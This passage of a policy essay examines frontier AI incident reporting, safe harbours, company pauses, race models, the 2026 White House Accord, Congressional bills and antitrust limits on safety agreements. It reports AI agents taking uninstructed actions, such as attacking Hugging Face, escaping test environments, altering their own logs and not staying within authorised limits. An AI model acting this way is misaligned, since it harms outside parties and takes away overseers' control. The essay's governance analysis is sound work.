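In October 2026, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents. The practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

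The guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on their task or the operator's ability to oversee them. The actions can happen during development, evaluation or use, and they don't have to affect anyone outside the company. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it, so if a criminal tricks an agent into stealing data, the theft doesn't count as a control incident.

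The Hugging Face attack fits this definition because the agents' task was to hack, but nobody had told them to attack another company. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment would also count, even if it breaches no computer system. According to the agencies, an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

The same guidance defines a near miss as an event that didn't become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. An agent that finds a way out of its test environment just before a monitor stops it would probably qualify. But companies have a lot of discretion in applying this definition, and the agencies have left a common severity score for future work. Without clearer criteria, AI companies could dismiss near misses as easily as FAA reviewers dismissed close encounters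 near Reagan National.

Under the guidance, companies should also set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them. That would help a victim that thinks it knows whose agents attacked it. Companies should run drills, monitor for unexpected activity and build ways to shut agents down quickly. These practices could prevent harm even if nobody outside the company reads a report.

State law might make some of this advice binding. California and New York can each designate a federal guidance document as an alternative to their own reporting rules if its standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer could then choose to follow the federal document, but would break state law if it failed to meet those standards. Illinois would accept only a federal document that also requires independent audits. But a company would have little reason to choose a broader federal definition over a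 state law that requires less.

### GovAI's proposals and the fear of lawsuits

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious events. Under these rules, California would have received a report on the Hugging Face case, and OpenAI could not have decided which weeks investigators could examine.

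Other recommendations would require developers to preserve specified data and make it easier to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face knew by July 16 that it had been attacked, but OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its agents until four days later. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports that the European Commission is also worried about lost records. In the Commission's view, information about what led up to a serious incident is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a company learns of it, so companies should record it continuously.

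GovAI also wants developers to plan how to fix what went wrong, with someone checking that they carry out the plans and that the rest of the industry hears the lessons. This addresses the lack of follow-up Macrae criticised in hospitals.

Requiring companies to report near misses could overwhelm a small state office, because near misses could be very common in tests meant to push a model to its limits. A narrower duty might cover only specific events, such as an agent reaching the open internet without permission or altering its own logs. This would leave companies less room to dispute what they must report and reduce the number of reports officials have to read.

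Lawsuits are the harder problem, because a victim's lawyer can learn from a candid report which safeguard failed and who knew about it. Reports of near misses are particularly risky, because they could later prove that the company knew of a danger before anybody was hurt. A careful company lawyer might therefore advise engineers to write as little as possible, or to treat an event as too minor to report.

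The state laws do little to calm that fear. They exempt reports from public records requests, but none of the three bars the state from using a report against the company that filed it. In Illinois, companies report directly to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for fines under the law. Aviation avoids this conflict by having pilots report to NASA instead of the FAA. The European Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether that will hold in practice.

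The fines for failing to report an incident are too small to outweigh a company's fear of legal costs. If a company expected a candid report to add $20 million to those costs, a $1 million fine wouldn't persuade it to file, even if the state were certain to catch it. The three states also can't suspend a company's permit, as California did with Cruise, because they don't issue permits for frontier models.

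GovAI proposes testing safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Near misses are the best place to start, since there is no victim whose claim the protection could defeat. A state could promise not to use a near-miss report as evidence against the company, and stop later plaintiffs from using it too. Those plaintiffs could still rely on the company's logs and their own records. A company that deliberately ignored a known danger should get no protection, just as a pilot who breaks the rules on purpose gets none.

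Legal protection for reports of incidents that do harm someone is harder to justify. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack, so it would not have needed a confidential report from OpenAI to bring a claim. But a smaller victim might not know that it had been hacked, let alone by whose agents. If the safe harbour also kept the report from that victim, the company would gain legal protection by telling the state and could do so without telling the victim. Any protection for these reports would need to come with a duty to inform the victim.

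## Whether common rules lower the cost of caution in frontier AI

Frontier AI companies often say they would be more careful if their rivals were too, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both written this idea into their safety policies. If being cautious alone puts a company at as much of a disadvantage as they suggest, a rule that binds everyone should make careful companies better off. But the claim is also a convenient excuse for doing less. One way to test it is to examine why both companies slowed down in 2026, when no law required them to.

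### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs. In April 2025 it added a clause about competitors. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The check on overall risk is easier to pass than it sounds, because criminals can already use the rival's poorly protected model and a second one may add little risk.

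In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models' abilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead contains a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still includes the appendix on competitors.

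Anthropic also gave a reason that has little to do with rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, a finding that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to make that finding. A common rule wouldn't solve this problem. If the law required the same safeguards or pause, every company would have an incentive to conclude that its model fell just short of that level, unless someone else made the judgement.

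A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the old text had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and that making the policy depend on other companies was a massive change. The critic seems right. Anthropic kept its unconditional promise until doing so looked expensive, as the two-firm example would predict for a company that restrains itself alone.

### The pauses of 2026

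After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It continued other research and kept its products on sale, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused more of its training, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

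These decisions show that the competitive penalty was not large enough to stop leading companies from pausing briefly, though it may still have been large. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI has an interest in making the cost and delays look large, and no outsider has measured them.

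The timing also makes the pauses poor evidence of how cautious companies would be in normal conditions. OpenAI had just had a public accident, so carrying on as before would have risked another, along with lawsuits and investigations. Anthropic was dealing with similar failures over the same weeks, which limited how much ground either company could lose to the other. A short pause also gives up much less ground than a long one. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival loses about 8 per cent of its lead by pausing for two weeks, and all of it by pausing for six months.

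A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web said that only the leaders are in a position to ease off, and asked whether xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. The Business Insider reporter who interviewed the employee took the more cynical view that OpenAI's pause let the company advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for restraint. These views could both be true, but either way the pauses provide no evidence of what a company in third or fourth place would do.

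### A race in which more information raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

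Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The second team does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can't go above that level without losing. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is 0.4, the leader can choose 0.5, and the chance falls to 50 per cent.

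If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, every team chooses the same safety level, μ/(*ne*), capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the enmity between them. For two teams with μ = 1 and full enmity, that level is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the same two teams know each other's capabilities, which differ by one third on average, the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent. More information makes the race more dangerous because a close second knows that cutting safety slightly will win it the race, and the leader has to cut its own safety in response. For a team that can't see its rivals' capabilities, the same cut only slightly improves its chance of winning.

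This result concerns information about who is ahead. It is not an argument against incident reporting, because the teams in the model already know exactly how dangerous their choices are, whereas real companies learn this partly from accidents. But companies that are required by law to publish their models' abilities show rivals how close the race is as well as informing the public about the danger.

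Armstrong and colleagues' model has no regulator, but one that sets a minimum safety level is easy to add. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, full enmity and a lead of 0.2.

| Minimum safety level | Rule binds both teams | Rule binds only the leader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 70% |

When the rule binds both teams, the second team can't go below the minimum, so the leader can use its whole lead for extra safety. With a minimum safety level of 0.3, the leader can choose 0.5. When the rule binds only the leader, the exempt team wins. With a minimum of 0.3, it wins at a safety level of 0.1, so the rule raises the chance of disaster from 80 to 90 per cent. With a minimum of 0.5, the leader is so slow that the exempt team can win at 0.3, which is safer than the leader would have been without a rule.

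The model is far too simple to predict real risks. It assumes that there is a single finish line and a single winner, and that safety attracts no customers. Reliable AI may well attract customers, just as well-maintained reactors made more money for their owners. The model is still useful because it shows how a weak rule exempting one developer can be worse than no rule when that developer is close behind.

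### When companies can cooperate

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield were more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that AI companies can sometimes cooperate on safety despite competing. Cooperation is more likely if each company trusts the others to be careful, would lose little by being careful alone, would gain little by being careless alone, and expects everyone to do much better if all are careful than if none are. (They count the gains from shared caution and the losses from shared carelessness separately, which makes five conditions.)

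Trust alone wouldn't help the two firms in the opening example, because a firm that is certain its rival will be safe still earns more by being unsafe (100) than by being safe (90). But suppose customers punish a firm for being the only unsafe one, so that it earns 88 instead of 100. Each firm then does best by matching its rival, since a firm that is safe alone still earns only 75, compared with 85 when both are unsafe. It should choose the safe design if it thinks its rival is more than 83 per cent likely to do the same. An inspector who can vouch for the rival could then persuade the firm to be safe without any fine.

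Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something like this in September 2026. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes his three steps. AI companies would first give independent evaluators ongoing access to their systems, similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on development, and governments would finally extend these limits worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The evaluators could increase trust between companies, but they would do little to reduce what a company gains by being careless while others are careful, and reducing that gain requires a penalty.

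### The rules on offer

None of the rules in force sets a minimum level of safety that every frontier developer has to meet. Some proposals come closer.

| Rule | What it does to safety choices | Whom it leaves out | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Company assesses risks against criteria it sets | Developers that don't offer models in the EU | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible recall |
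| California, New York and Illinois laws | Company follows its own framework; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | Companies with revenue of $500 million or less, for most duties | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
| White House Accord | Company promises internal checks, an outside auditor and a board committee | Everyone except six signatories | None in law |
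| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Outside evaluators review companies; a court can halt a model | Companies with less AI revenue and research spending | Court order, in extreme cases |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Audits and safety assessments; government can suspend a model | Models below a computing threshold | Emergency order, in extreme cases |
| OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53 | Monitoring and stronger security during training and testing | Smaller developers, if SB 53's threshold applies | SB 53's fines, if unchanged |

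The European Commission's first list of signatories to the EU Code, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the AI Act. Under the Code, companies must not go ahead with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. But each company writes its own test of what is acceptable, so a cautious company can still set itself a stricter test than its rivals.

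The state laws have the same weakness, and Illinois's audits will only partly fix it. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes the audits as compliance audits. An auditor may catch a company that ignores its framework, but a company with an undemanding framework should pass easily. The chemical industry's outside audits checked management systems in much the same way and had no measurable effect on emissions. Audits could also encourage companies to promise less, since strict promises are harder to keep.

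The fines differ enormously. Suppose a company with $30 billion in annual revenue could gain $200 million by releasing a model a month early without a safeguard its framework promises. None of the state fines would deter it. The EU's maximum fine would be $900 million, so a chance of just over 22 per cent of having to pay it would outweigh the gain. It is not yet clear whether EU officials will impose fines close to the maximum.

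### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign.

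Each company promised four layers of oversight. Technical controls should monitor a model's abilities and stop it from hacking other systems, an internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator should check them again, and an independent board committee should oversee all this. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so each company can pick its own auditor and use different tests from its rivals.

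Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but for now a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment. The nuclear industry's self-policing worked with the backing of a regulator that could shut a plant, and nobody has that power over the Accord's signatories. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. If lawmakers later adopt those standards, the Accord may turn out to be a useful first draft.

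### Bills in Congress

Anthropic shared a draft bill with members of Congress in the autumn. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the most serious kinds.

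The Commerce Department could also ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Such an order would cost a developer far more than any state fine, but the bill would do nothing to stop companies from competing by lowering safety standards where the risk is below that threshold. The attack on Hugging Face did far less than $1 billion in damage, so a judge would have to decide whether it showed that a much worse attack was foreseeable.

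According to Baker Botts, the framework behind the bill covers only developers of very large models whose AI revenue exceeds $500 million a year or whose AI research budget exceeds $1 billion a year. The spending test improves on the state laws because a well-funded newcomer can build a dangerous model before it has any customers.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Internal use matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. Trahan has been reworking the bill since the November elections, and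 the new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in those elections, but with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, they are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, and that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Other proposals range from a compulsory "kill switch" to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

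### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI was among the large companies that opposed California's first frontier AI bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and it didn't support SB 53 until the governor had signed it. In August 2026 it asked California to add a monitoring duty to SB 53, and also asked for better protection of models in development against cyberattacks and against the models' own attempts to get around security. The Next Web reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to impose a pause.

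The monitoring rule would constrain what companies do more directly than anything in the current state laws, since a company either watches its agents during training or doesn't. OpenAI's support for the rule fits the theory that caution carries a competitive penalty, because a company that has already paid for expensive safeguards after an accident would want its rivals to pay for them too.

Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote in the Guardian that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race while fighting sensible rules. He noted that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws. Whether a company supports or opposes a rule is weak evidence of whether the rule is good. A better test is what the rule would make the company do. OpenAI's proposal does fairly well by that test because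 it would have covered OpenAI's own agents in July.

### A moat around the incumbents

Rules with high fixed costs favour big companies. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals would push costs onto "smaller upstarts" and slow them down by requiring staff, technology and review committees. In 2025, while lobbying for fewer state rules, OpenAI itself warned that large firms could absorb compliance costs but young ones often could not. A rule that costs $50 million a year to follow would take 10 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but less than 0.2 per cent from one that earns $30 billion. An incumbent could therefore reasonably prefer a costly rule to a cheap one.

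The usual answer is to exempt small companies, as all three state laws and Anthropic's proposal do to some extent. That protects start-ups below the threshold, but not a company that has just crossed it and has to compete with one sixty times its size. Lawmakers could help such a company by phasing in its duties or paying for part of its testing. They could also avoid rules that only one company knows how to satisfy, which was the worry about table-saw patents.

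Exemptions can also be dangerous, and in the race model the most dangerous case was an exempt developer close behind the leader. A threshold based on what a model can do would be better than one based on revenue, because it would exempt a small company making a weak model but not one making a dangerous model. Someone would still have to measure that capability reliably, and Anthropic's old policy showed why a company shouldn't do this alone.

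Kimura himself said that the rules could both entrench OpenAI and be necessary. The degree of entrenchment depends on details such as fixed costs and thresholds, so the risk is more a reason to design a rule carefully than to have none.

### Developers outside the rules

American rules don't bind a lab in China that trains a model and publishes its weights for anyone to download. Lehane says such open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones. If so, a rule that slows American companies by six months might give the lead to developers who ignore it. Criminals who want a model without safeguards could in any case wait a few months and download one. Car safety standards don't have this problem because foreign cars have to pass through customs.

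A government can still bind foreign companies that want to sell in its market, as the EU does. It can also try to keep its own companies far enough ahead that they can give up some of their lead for safety. In the race model, a bigger lead, like lower enmity, lets the leader be more careful. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to Lau and colleagues. But export controls could also increase enmity, and chips are hard to track.

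The gap matters more for some dangers than for others. A safeguard that stops a closed model from helping to design a weapon loses much of its value once a similar open model appears. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company and were running under its control, so a common American rule on containing agents could have prevented that attack whatever Chinese developers did. Because the most capable models are also the first to create new dangers, rules for the few companies that build them would prevent some harms even if other developers did not join.

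Amodei's third step, a worldwide agreement with inspections, would remove the gap if it worked. Holland & Knight calls it the most distant and speculative of the three.

### Floors that age and floors that become ceilings

AI changes faster than legislatures can update laws. A threshold of 10^26 computing operations will seem low as chips improve, and it could miss dangerous models that need less computing power. A fixed test also soon loses its value because developers learn to pass it. SB 53 was less than seven months old when the largest AI incident so far fell outside California's reading of the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

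Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who wrote a similar bill, criticised a plan to block state AI laws for three years, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

A federal minimum becomes a maximum if the law also bars states from requiring more. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's November revision would keep state laws that offer stronger protection. The industry's case for a single standard has some merit, since companies can't easily follow fifty conflicting sets of rules. At the panel Keith covered, the privacy advocate Alan Butler suggested that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them nationally.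 Companies would then have one set of rules to follow, and nobody would lose protection.

Companies can also turn a legal minimum into a ceiling themselves. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do it. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, cites the case as a warning for AI companies. AI companies that meet regularly to write common standards could also end up treating a minimum as a ceiling, perhaps without meaning to.

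The legislature can partly solve the problem of ageing rules by setting the goal, such as preventing agents from reaching outside systems without permission, and letting an agency update the tests. New York's new office can already add reporting requirements this way. The agency needs people who understand the technology, and it will face pressure to relax each update, as carmakers have shown with automatic braking. Even an old minimum is better than none if it leaves companies and states free to go beyond it.

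### Safety agreements and competition law

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal outright, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output, and weigh the benefits and harms of others. Holland & Knight warns that a court might treat a joint promise to slow AI development as a restriction on output, in which case a good motive probably wouldn't make it legal. An agreement to share safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would carry much less legal risk.

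AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". Their suspicion is understandable, because companies that agree to release models more slowly can also spend less on research and charge more for existing models, and customers couldn't easily tell that agreement from one made for safety.

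Most of the competition experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that restricted competition. Such guidance has a precedent from 2014, when federal agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks as long as they did not discuss prices, output or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that similar guidance could cover incident reports, weaknesses in models and methods of defence. Guidance would help less with release dates or limits on training, which matter most for slowing a race.

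Guidance also doesn't stop private lawsuits. One has already accused leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Whatever its merits, company lawyers will consider it before their firms next meet with rivals.

A company can pause or let in outside evaluators without any agreement with its competitors. If Congress sets a minimum that binds everyone, companies that obey it are following the law, not conspiring, and American law generally protects competitors who lobby for such a law together. The competition-law risk is therefore a good argument against letting companies write and enforce the rules among themselves, but not against a public rule.
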